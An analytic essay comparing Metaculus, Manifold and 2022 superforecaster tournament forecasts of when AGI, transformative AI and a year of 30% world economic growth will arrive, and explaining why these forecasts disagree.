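Barnett and a user called will_aldred wrote another date question, *When will we have transformative AI?*, which opened on Metaculus in November 2023. It may not be a second forecast of growth, because Longterm Wiki describes the event as AI that compresses decades of scientific and technological progress into years, and gives no growth rate. That description is the wiki's own summary and may not match the question's resolution criteria.

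The two medians have stayed more than a decade apart. Two of the readings are undated, but judging by the number of forecasters on the AI question, they were taken between July and October 2025.

| Reading | Forecasters on the AI question | Transformative AI | 30% growth | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 155 | June 2037 | October 2050 | 13.3 |
| Undated | 156 | February 2039 | October 2050 | 11.7 |
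| Undated | 161 | November 2039 | January 2052 | 12.2 |
| October 2025 | 163 | May 2042 | January 2055 | 12.7 |
| February 2026 | 169 | May 2040 | October 2059 | 19.4 |

Until October 2025, the AI date moved about five years later and the growth date about four. A more cautious view of AI could explain both changes. The dates then moved in opposite directions, which a change of view about AI can't fully explain.

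The gap of twelve or thirteen years could arise without any lag between transformative AI and growth. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave transformative AI a 25% chance by April 2031, 50% by May 2042 and 75% by January 2069. If growth followed at once in 80% of cases and never in the rest, the chance of growth by any date would be 0.8 times the chance of transformative AI by that date.

| Chance of 30% growth | Chance of transformative AI needed | Date this implies | Date on the growth question |
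|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31% | Early 2034 | December 2035 |
| 50% | 62.5% | Late 2055 | January 2055 |
| 75% | 94% | After 2100 | 2123 |

A single probability that growth follows capable AI comes close to reproducing all three quartiles of the growth forecast. The last row relies on the other readings of the AI question, in which 10 to 12% of the probability falls after 2100. Barnett gave a similar figure in 2025, 70 to 80%. The fit may be luck, since the two groups of forecasters differ, and a somewhat higher probability combined with a lag of a few years would fit about as well.

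The same method can explain why, after October, the growth date moved almost five years later even though the AI date moved earlier. If the whole AI distribution moved two years earlier, as its median did, a growth median of October 2059 implies a conditional growth probability of about 73%. Slightly more doubt about the economics would then have outweighed the earlier AI date.

### The bet with Caplan

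Barnett's bet with Bryan Caplan depends on whether the same event happens by 1 January 2043. On 21 December 2024, 37 Metaculus users gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning, implying a 15% chance of a year of 30% growth. Ten days later, Caplan's chance was 84.4%, and the middle half of the forecasts had narrowed from 75–92% to 80–91%, with the same number of forecasters.

In October 2025, forecasters on the date question put a 25% chance on 30% growth by December 2035, seven years before the bet ends. Interpolating between that date and their median gives 34% by the start of 2043, more than double the 15% on the bet. Interpolating between the later quartiles from February 2026 still gives 30%.

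The readings of the two questions are ten months apart, but that probably doesn't explain why their forecasts differ. The median on the date question moved later during 2025, so in December 2024 that question may well have implied a probability above 34%.

A more likely reason is that different people answered. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warns that community predictions on related Metaculus questions can be fairly inconsistent for this reason. The way users enter their forecasts may also contribute. On a yes-or-no question, someone who thinks 30% growth very unlikely can enter 5%. On a date question, users shape a curve over a range of years. Someone who expects the event never to happen has to push most of the curve past the end of the range, and will look more optimistic than they are if they don't.

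### Peak growth this century

In 2022, Metaculus forecasts of the first year of 30% growth and of the century's fastest year of growth did not yet contradict each other. That February, users' median forecast for growth in the fastest year was 12%, and they gave a 70% chance that growth would stay below 30% until 2100. Their median date for the first year of 30% growth was 2127, which is consistent with a 30% chance of reaching it by 2100.

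Metaculus forecasts on the date question then changed, while those on the peak question stayed the same. In August 2026 the median forecast for peak growth this century was 11.3%, with an upper quartile of 28.9%, which put the chance of growth passing 30% at a little under 25%. Six months earlier, forecasts on the date question had implied a chance of roughly 63% by 2100.

The peak forecast fell slightly after 2022, when it should have risen if forecasters in general had become much more confident about explosive growth. This doesn't show that the date question is wrong, because the peak question has few forecasters and some may not have looked at it for years. But it does mean that the fall from 2127 to the 2050s reflects the opinions of the people who answer one question, and perhaps mainly of those who answered it most recently.

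A median peak of 11.3% is also strange to take literally, because few people have a clear story in which growth reaches 11% and stops. Growth in the fastest year of the six decades before 2022 was 6.6%, according to the contest essay. Someone who expects ordinary growth would guess a peak near that, and someone who expects AI to transform the economy would guess 30% or much more. Combining forecasts from these two groups can easily produce a median that neither group expects.

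### Questions that agree with the date

Forecasts on some other questions are consistent with those on the date question. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 43% chance that world output would double within some four-year interval before 2050, which requires average growth of 19% a year. Forecasts on the date question implied the same 43% chance of a single year of 30% growth by 2050. The two events are different, but they should happen close together if growth is accelerating.

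Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) had a median of December 2052 in June 2025, with quartiles of December 2037 and 2123. These dates are almost the same as those for 30% growth, although 6% is a much lower threshold. A single year at 30% and nine at 3.4% average about 6%, so a sudden acceleration would meet both conditions at nearly the same time. The 36 forecasters seem to expect growth either to stay near its usual rate or to accelerate abruptly, without a long period at 6 or 8%.

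In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' question *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* was 4.39%, and the upper quartile was 6.01%. A one-in-four chance of 30% growth in the mid-2030s therefore depends on growth rising very steeply within a few years. In Davidson's simulation, it rises from 8.6% to 33% in three years.

Forecasters also expected world energy use to lag behind output. In October 2025, the median Metaculus date for energy consumption to exceed 130% of every previous year was August 2073, more than 18 years after the median for output. The lower quartiles were much closer, at April 2038 for energy and December 2035 for output. People who expect explosive growth soon may think it will need a comparable surge in energy, while the later medians partly reflect doubt that either will happen. Only 40 people had answered the energy question, so the difference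 could again reflect who answered.

A forecast from only seven people is harder to reconcile with a date in the late 2050s. They estimated how much computation the largest AI training run will have used before the first year of 30% growth, and their median in February 2026 was $3.7 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, according to the copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI's GATE model starts from $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025. If physical computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year from there, as it has since 2020, the largest run would reach the median in about 2032. The seven may expect growth in computation to slow sharply, or training runs to stop growing during a long delay before the economy responds. Or they may expect explosive growth much sooner than the 114 do.

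### Manifold's prices

Manifold has markets on whether 30% growth will happen by several different deadlines. A price of 45% means traders pay 45 units of play money for a share that pays 100 if the event happens.

| Deadline | Price | Date of price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3% | 9 July 2025 | 19 |
| Before 2035 | 25% | 25 May 2025 | 44 |
| Before 2043 | 45% | 1 July 2025 | 30 |

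The 2043 version of *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* covers the event that Barnett and Caplan bet on, as Barnett says in a comment there. Forecasts made within a year of each other put its probability at 15% on one Metaculus question, 34% by interpolation from another, and 45% on Manifold. If the Manifold price kept rising with the deadline at the same rate as between the 2035 and 2043 deadlines, it would reach 50% for a deadline of about 2045, five years before Metaculus' median at the time.

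Some traders misread the rule. In the comments on the 2035 market, one thought that output had grown by 9% in 2021 and found it preposterous that growth could triple. Barnett replied that growth that year was only about 2.6% when measured from the previous peak. The correct figure makes a year of 30% look even more remote, but Barnett was asking whether something like the Industrial Revolution would happen again, and his argument didn't rest on recent growth.

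The 2043 market has also been inconsistent with a sister market for 2040. When the 2040 price was 36%, a user advertised an arbitrage opportunity between the two. A longer deadline can't make the event less likely, so traders can make a guaranteed profit if 2043 shares cost less than 2040 shares. By July 2025 the 2043 price was above 36%.

Prices for more extreme growth are a better test of how carefully people trade. In April 2025, *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* gave a 14% chance that output would rise about a hundredfold in one year before 2035, which means doubling every 55 days. The chance given for growth above 30% by the same deadline was 25%. Together these imply that if growth passed 30%, it would more likely than not also reach 10,000%. One commenter objected that nobody could multiply raw materials or the workforce by a hundred in a year.

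For deadlines before 2027, 30% growth and 10,000% growth both traded at 3% on Manifold, which makes no sense as a pair of probabilities. In July 2025 the chance of 30% growth by the end of 2026 was surely far below 3%, and the chance of 10,000% growth was smaller still. A price that low seems to be a floor on Manifold, where nobody finds it worth trading any lower.

### Small rewards for distant forecasts

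The floor follows from simple arithmetic. Let *m* be the market price, *p* the probability that a trader believes, and *T* the number of years until the deadline. A trader who bets against the event and holds the shares to the end expects a yearly return of

$$r = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-m}\right)^{1/T} - 1$$

In July 2025, a user certain that growth would not reach 30% before 2027 could pay 97 in play money and collect 100 eighteen months later, a return of about 2% a year. The same user could probably earn a higher return on a market that resolved sooner, such as one on an election the following month.

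The 2043 market gives traders less reason to correct the price. A trader who fully believes Metaculus's 15% would think a price of 45% is far too high, but would expect to earn only 2.5% a year by betting against it. A trader who believes 34% would expect to earn 1% a year. Traders can sell early if the price moves their way, but their profit then depends on other people changing their minds, not on growth.

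Timing probably also pushes the price up, because people who bet on 30% growth would collect when the statistics showed it, whereas people who bet against it must wait until 2043. A comment on the market suggests a reason the price could instead be too low. The commenter hopes for no such growth because it "would be the end of humankind", and a trader who expected that outcome would have no reason to buy, since nobody would be alive to collect.

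Metaculus scores have a similar weakness, even though forecasting there doesn't tie up money. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a score is averaged from a question's opening to its scheduled close, counting as zero any time before the user's first forecast or after an early resolution. The growth question is open for a little over 29 years. If growth passed 30% at the start of 2036, someone who had forecast it perfectly since the start of 2026 would get credit for ten of those years, about a third of the full score.

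Those zeros stop users from gaming a question by forecasting a high probability early on, when only a "yes" can settle it, and a low one near the end. The scoring rule is also "proper", meaning that users get the best expected score by entering what they believe. Metaculus therefore gives users no reason to lie about 30% growth, but it also gives them very little reason to think hard about it or to update their forecasts when they change their minds. At the latest median, October 2059, the question would resolve almost ten years after it closed to forecasts.

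Betting directly against another person can avoid some of this. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* lets MacAskill and the other bettors keep their money until the bet ends, so neither side gives up investment returns while waiting. The stakes are adjusted for inflation and paid as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter. But each side has to trust the other to pay, possibly as late as 2034. The odds are also easier to interpret than a thinly traded price. If everyone bet to make money, those backing fast growth thought it more than 20% likely and their opponents thought it less. Some distortion remains, because winnings are worth less in an economic boom. MacAskill's side might therefore want better odds than its beliefs alone justify. However, he has arranged for his own winnings to go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need the money more in such a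 boom.

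## Metaculus questions that separate AGI from the growth after it

Metaculus users also forecast AGI's arrival separately from the growth after it. In *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), they forecast the arrival date. On another question, they estimate the chance of 30% growth within fifteen years of human-level AI. On a third, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, they estimate the time between AGI and output reaching 25% above its previous peak. Comparing the three gives a rough test of why the median date for 30% growth moved from 2127 to the 2050s and then later again.

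| Reading | 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | Years from AGI to 25% growth | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 67% | 3.6 | 2055 |
| October 2022 | | | 2040 |
| October 2024 | 57% | 3.4 | November 2031 |
| Early 2025 | 60% | 4.0 | April 2030 |
| Summer 2025 | | 4.2 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 58% | 3.4 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | 4.1 | April 2033 |
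| Mid-2026 | | 3.4 | February 2033 |
| Autumn 2026 | | | November 2030 |

(The November 2031 date is undated, but it is older than February 2025 and probably close to the other two readings in its row.)

Only the forecast date for AGI moved far, and much of that change happened within a few months. The median was already 2040 by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). A team in the forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes wrote at the time that the AGI date had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", and attributed this to new models such as the chatbot LaMDA and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. This part of the revision looks like a response to news about AI.

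The median lag has stayed between 3.4 and 4.2 years, but the distribution around it has changed. In February 2022, the middle half of the forecast lay entirely after AGI, according to the Metaculus contest essay. By the winter of 2024–25, Metaculus showed it running from 2.2 years before AGI to 13.8 years after. Forecasters had started to take seriously the possibility that fast growth comes before AGI, as it does in Davidson's simulation and in GATE.

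The tails are harder to believe. The 62 forecasters put 5.3% on growth arriving more than fifty years *before* AGI, which requires AGI to be at least fifty years away. The much larger group on the AGI question put perhaps 7% on AGI arriving that late. Some people probably submitted a wide distribution without thinking about its tails.

### Three kinds of AGI

By the essay's summary, the first general AI system has to be indistinguishable from a person to judges who question it with text, images and sound. It also has to assemble something like a model car, answer questions in many fields, turn a description of a simple program into working code, and explain what it is doing. It doesn't have to be cheap or able to run a warehouse, so a laboratory demonstration could resolve the question years before anyone built enough robots to affect world output.

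Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has easier criteria, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. In October 2025, its median forecast was October 2027, almost six years earlier than the stronger version's. The conditional question defines human-level AI by its own criteria. The essay treats these as strict enough to be equivalent to the stronger version's, and the calculations below do the same.

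Forecasters have sometimes confused these definitions. In February 2022 they expected weak AGI in 2042 and superintelligence 6 or 14 months later, depending on the definition. They expected the stronger AGI more than ten years after superintelligence, even though a superintelligent system would easily qualify as the stronger AGI.

### From 2127 to 2051

The essay first tried to reconcile the forecasts. Forecasters gave AGI a 75% chance by 2090, and 67% of 75% is about 50%. Allowing the full fifteen years, the chance of 30% growth should therefore reach one half by about 2105, but the forecast on the date question was 2127. The essay suggested several reasons why growth might not follow AGI: the systems could be too expensive to copy, an AI disaster could damage the economy, or 30% growth could be too hard to achieve even for a superintelligence. In support of growth following AGI, it cited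 a simple model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machine workers raise growth from 4.3% a year to 45%.

Under the 0.5/*q* rule, the growth median falls at the 75th percentile of the AGI date when *q* is 0.67 and at the 86th when *q* is 0.58. That drop in *q* alone would delay the growth median by 39 years on the February 2022 AGI forecast and by 16 years on the October 2025 forecast.

Both figures require a guess about the AGI distribution beyond its upper quartile. Suppose that the wait for AGI is lognormal, as in the reconstruction of Barnett's forecast. Let *m* be the median wait, *u* the wait at the upper quartile, *L* the median lag, and *z* the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve reaches a probability of 0.5/*q*. The growth median is then

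$$m\left(\frac{u}{m}\right)^{z/0.674} + L$$

years away. In late 2024, Metaculus had an AGI median of November 2031 and an upper quartile of April 2042, so *m* is about 7.1 years and *u* about 17.5. With *q* at 0.57, *z* is 1.16 and the formula gives 37 years, or about 2062. The same steps for February 2022 give 2093.

Combining the parts therefore gives a move of 31 years, from 2093 to 2062, but the forecast on the date question moved by 76 years. In autumn 2024, Metaculus listed the growth median as March 2051 beside the 57%, which supports the earlier unconfirmed reading. The table divides each change between the parts, averaging over the two orders in which they can be changed.

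| Period | AGI date | Chance that growth follows | Lag | Unexplained | Actual change in the growth median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to October 2024 | −63 years | +32 | 0 | −45 | −76 |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | +6 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | −2 | No reading | +1 | +6 | +5 |

In the first period, the earlier AGI date moved the growth median roughly six decades earlier, while growing doubt about the economics moved it three decades later. The unexplained 45 years are a large discrepancy in dates but a much smaller one in probability. In February 2022, the component questions together implied a 57% chance of 30% growth by 2127, seven points above the date question's 50%. In October 2024, they implied a 46% chance by March 2051, four points below the date question's 50%.

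One can also use the growth dates to solve for *q*, the chance of growth following AGI. This gives 59% in February 2022 and 62% in both October 2024 and October 2025, so the people forecasting growth behaved as if *q* had barely changed. With *q* held at 60%, the growth median would still have moved from 2119 to 2054, which is 65 of the 76 years.

Either way, the date moved earlier from 2127 because of changed expectations about AI or a change in who was answering. A more favourable view of economic growth can't explain the move, because the direct estimate of *q* fell over the same period.

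### Why 58% is a low reading of *q*

The conditional question counts only growth that comes within fifteen years of human-level AI. In October 2025, the upper quartile of the Metaculus forecast on the lag question was 13.7 years, so nearly a quarter of the probability lay beyond fifteen years. If 76% of the probability lies within fifteen years, the 58% forecast on the conditional question implies about a 76% chance (0.58/0.76) that the growth ever comes.

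This correction removes an apparent contradiction. Forecasters on the date question gave a 75% chance of 30% growth by 2123, which would be impossible if growth followed AGI in only 58% of cases and had no other cause. With 76%, and AGI very likely to exist by then, the two forecasts almost agree. The correction also helps explain the published median of January 2055. The simple formula gives 2064 for the October 2025 forecasts, nine years too late, but using the full distribution of lags puts the chance of 30% growth by January 2055 at about 49%.

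A figure of 76% is within Barnett's 2025 range of 70 to 80% and close to the 80% that reproduces the growth date from the transformative AI question.

The agreement is closer than the data justify. On Metaculus in December 2024, the middle half of the answers to the conditional question ranged from 25% to 75%. Someone at 25% has no median date for the growth, while someone at 75% would put that median only a little later than the 67th percentile of their AGI date. The community's 59% depends on the balance between these two views.

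The choice between median and mean matters as much. In October 2024 the median answer was 57% and the mean was 51.7%. With the same forecasts, using the mean answer instead of the median in the 0.5/*q* rule moves the growth median from 2062 to about 2110, the 97th percentile of the AGI date.

The number of forecasters also differs between questions. About 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will arrive, 174 have answered the conditional question, 114 have forecast when 30% growth will occur, and fewer than 70 have estimated the lag. In September 2025, the 43 forecasters on Metaculus's question about Caplan's bet still gave 30% growth by 2043 a 15% chance, while forecasts on the component questions implied about 38%.

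### The later drift

Between October 2024 and October 2025 the growth median moved almost four years later, and a more cautious view of AI is enough to explain the change. The AGI median moved a year and a half later, and the upper quartile, which matters more here, moved three years later, to June 2045. The rise in *q* from 57% to 58% should have offset half of this, but the offset may not be real, because Metaculus rounds *q* to a whole per cent and a one-point change shifts the result of this calculation by about three years.

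Over the following four months, by contrast, the growth median moved from January 2055 to October 2059 while the AGI median moved slightly earlier, to April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The lag rose by 0.7 years, so the rest of the shift in the growth median must have come from a lower *q*, a longer tail on the AGI date, or a few people updating their forecasts. A fall in *q* of about two percentage points would be enough to explain it, but there is no reading of the conditional question from that winter to check this against.

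Forecasts on another question weakly support a falling *q*. Forecasters estimate growth directly in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024). Between June 2025 and autumn 2026, the median fell from 9.4% to 7.4% and the upper quartile from 23.3% to 11.6%. Only three people joined in that time, bringing the total to 35. The upper quartile halved, so forecasters with high estimates had left, lowered their estimates or lost weight to newer forecasts.

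These answers fit badly with those to the lag question. If a year of 25% growth eventually follows AGI in about three quarters of cases, and arrives within 3.4 years in half of those, the chance of one within five years of AGI is about 40%. That is hard to reconcile with the same people putting only a quarter of their probability on average growth above 11.6%. A separate group of 28 expects 39.7% of Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% today, which would be a very large replacement of labour to accompany growth of 7%.

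One explanation for a falling *q* is that forecasters now have a less capable system in mind when they predict AGI. When they expected it in 2055, they may have imagined a system that could do anything. A system that passes the tests in 2030 is easier to imagine as an extension of current models, with gaps and high running costs. Consistent with this, the expected time from weak AGI to superintelligence has lengthened, from 6 or 14 months in February 2022 to 28 months in autumn 2026. If this is right, the earlier AGI date partly reflects a less demanding idea of AGI, and some of the wait that used to come before AGI now comes after it. Erdil and Besiroglu's cost calculation gives another reason for *q* to be lower when AGI comes sooner, because the hardware to run it will be more expensive.

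The Metaculus median for AGI has since moved again, from February 2033 in June 2026 to November 2030 by autumn, when the upper quartile was October 2036. If *q* within fifteen years were still 58%, the formula would put 30% growth at about 2048. A growth median that stayed near 2059 would mean that forecasters had become more doubtful about AGI's economic effects, or that few of those who answered the growth question had returned to update their forecasts.

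### Doubling in four years

Metaculus forecasts of a four-year doubling in world output rose while the predicted date of the first year of 30% growth moved later. In December 2024, the forecast on *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* was 34% for a doubling completed before 2050. It had risen to 43% by September 2025 and was unchanged in October. Over roughly the same year, the probability of a year of 30% growth by 2050, as implied by the date question, fell from 49% to 43%.

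This is consistent, because neither event requires the other. An economy that grows by 16%, 18%, 20% and 22% in successive years doubles in four years without ever growing by 30% in one year. A single year of 30% growth followed by a return to 3% wouldn't double it in that time. Forecasters who came to expect a more gradual acceleration could therefore raise one probability and lower the other.

But forecasters don't seem to have changed their minds about how abrupt the acceleration will be. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) concerns whether world output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. The forecast stood at 57% with 221 forecasters, and was still 57% in October 2025 with 222. If forecasters had come to expect more gradual growth, the probability should have risen.

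The difference between a deadline and a median doesn't explain why the two diverged, because the chance of a year of 30% growth by 2050, the same deadline, also fell. In principle it could have. If forecasters become more confident both that fast growth will come before 2040 and that it will never come, the chance by a fixed year can rise while the median moves later.

The make-up of the crowd is a simpler explanation. Kiely's (2020) doubling question had 92 forecasters in October 2025, one more than in December 2024. In December 2024, a quarter of them put the chance of a doubling at 5% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. With forecasters so divided, two or three new answers on one side could account for the whole nine-point rise.

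### The 2022 tournament

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who find explosive growth absurd may skip questions about it. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited forecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and had them argue with each other. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had records of accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments, and the experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks.

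Participants went through four stages, first forecasting alone and then working in teams. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. These incentives encourage effort, but under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who believed everyone else was wrong would have scored better by hiding that belief.

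One question was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year by 2100. That is half the usual 30% threshold, so a forecaster's probability of 30% growth should be no higher than their answer to this question. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers asked participants the same question in a survey without rewards or discussion. Hadshar compares the survey and tournament forecasts of people who took part in both.

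| Group | Tournament | Follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The AI experts' figure fell from 25% to 5% within months, and ChatGPT was released in between. Only five AI experts answered in the tournament, while 23 answered the survey, so the second figure comes mostly from different people and the drop is not a revision. The superforecasters' figure is much more reliable, because it hardly moved when the number answering more than doubled.

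The superforecasters' estimate was also much lower than that of Metaculus users. In February 2022, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance of growth above 30% by 2100. Eight months later, the superforecasters gave a less than 3% chance of growth above 15%. This tenfold difference between the two groups is larger than the change in either group's probability over the whole period.

The superforecasters still thought AGI was likely, giving a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm by 2100 that it exists. They forecast 2060 for "advanced AI", which has to show wide knowledge and pass a two-hour test against determined human judges, while the experts forecast 2046. Dividing 2.75%, their probability of 15% growth, by 75% suggests that they gave AGI less than a 4% chance of producing even that much growth.

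The survey's definition was harder to meet. It required AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or something equally transformative. The organisers also asked about the chance of 15% growth by 2070, and they called growth at that rate transformative AI.

| Group | AGI by 2070 | 15% growth by 2070 | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 29% |
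| All experts | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| AI experts | 20% | 15% | 75% |

The last column is a crude estimate of *q*, because a ratio of medians may not match any individual forecaster's estimate. But it suggests that the experts agreed with Metaculus users about the AI's economic effects and differed mainly on when it would arrive, while the superforecasters were more sceptical about both.

The survey answers are inconsistent. The superforecasters' median probability of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, and the experts' was 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100, even though extra years can't make an event less likely. Some individuals must have contradicted themselves, because if everyone had given the later date at least as high a probability, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too. The most likely reason is the wording, since one question referred to "transformative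 AI" and the other only to output. Wording mattered for AGI as well. Among superforecasters, 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed with the statement that it would arise within fifty years.

As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. Hadshar notes that teams arguing for early dates cited Cotra's 2022 revision and the falling medians on Metaculus, so treating the tournament, Cotra's revision and the Metaculus medians as independent evidence would count some of it twice.

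### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

The tournament also covered hardware prices, training budgets and algorithms, so the Forecasting Research Institute could put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. It kept her training requirement, for which it had no tournament forecasts.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
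| Years for the largest training budget to double | 2.5 at first | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Resulting chance that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |

Budgets account for more of the difference than any other input. A budget that doubles every 8.4 years grows about eightfold between 2025 and 2050, while one that doubled every 2.5 years throughout would grow a thousandfold. Many superforecasters started from current costs and added a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra worked out what a company might pay for a transformative system. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' numbers also move the median of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' numbers move it to 2052.

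Some of these inputs proved wrong almost at once. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and by 2023 Epoch AI estimated that one had already cost more. Their forecast for hardware prices had also failed by then, though part of the gap arose because the question was about retail prices, and large companies pay less. They expected faster progress than Cotra only on algorithms, and even there Epoch AI soon estimated a halving time of nine months. These errors are a good reason to discount their dates for AI, but a much weaker reason to discount their economic forecasts.

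Even with those slow trends, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that a transformative system is affordable by 2070. The superforecasters put the chance of 15% growth by that year at 3.75%, about a ninth as high. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* warns against treating the 35% as the superforecasters' opinion, since they probably wouldn't have accepted Cotra's assumptions.

Their 13% for AGI by 2070 roughly divides the gap between 35% and 3.75% into two parts. The drop from 35% to 13% is a factor of 2.7, and the drop from 13% to 3.75% is a factor of 3.5. On a logarithmic scale, a little under half of the gap comes from doubt that the AI will exist by 2070, and the rest from doubt that output will then grow by even 15% a year. The first part also includes a difference in definition, because AI that fully replaces human labour is a harder target than a model that could speed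 up growth if people used it.
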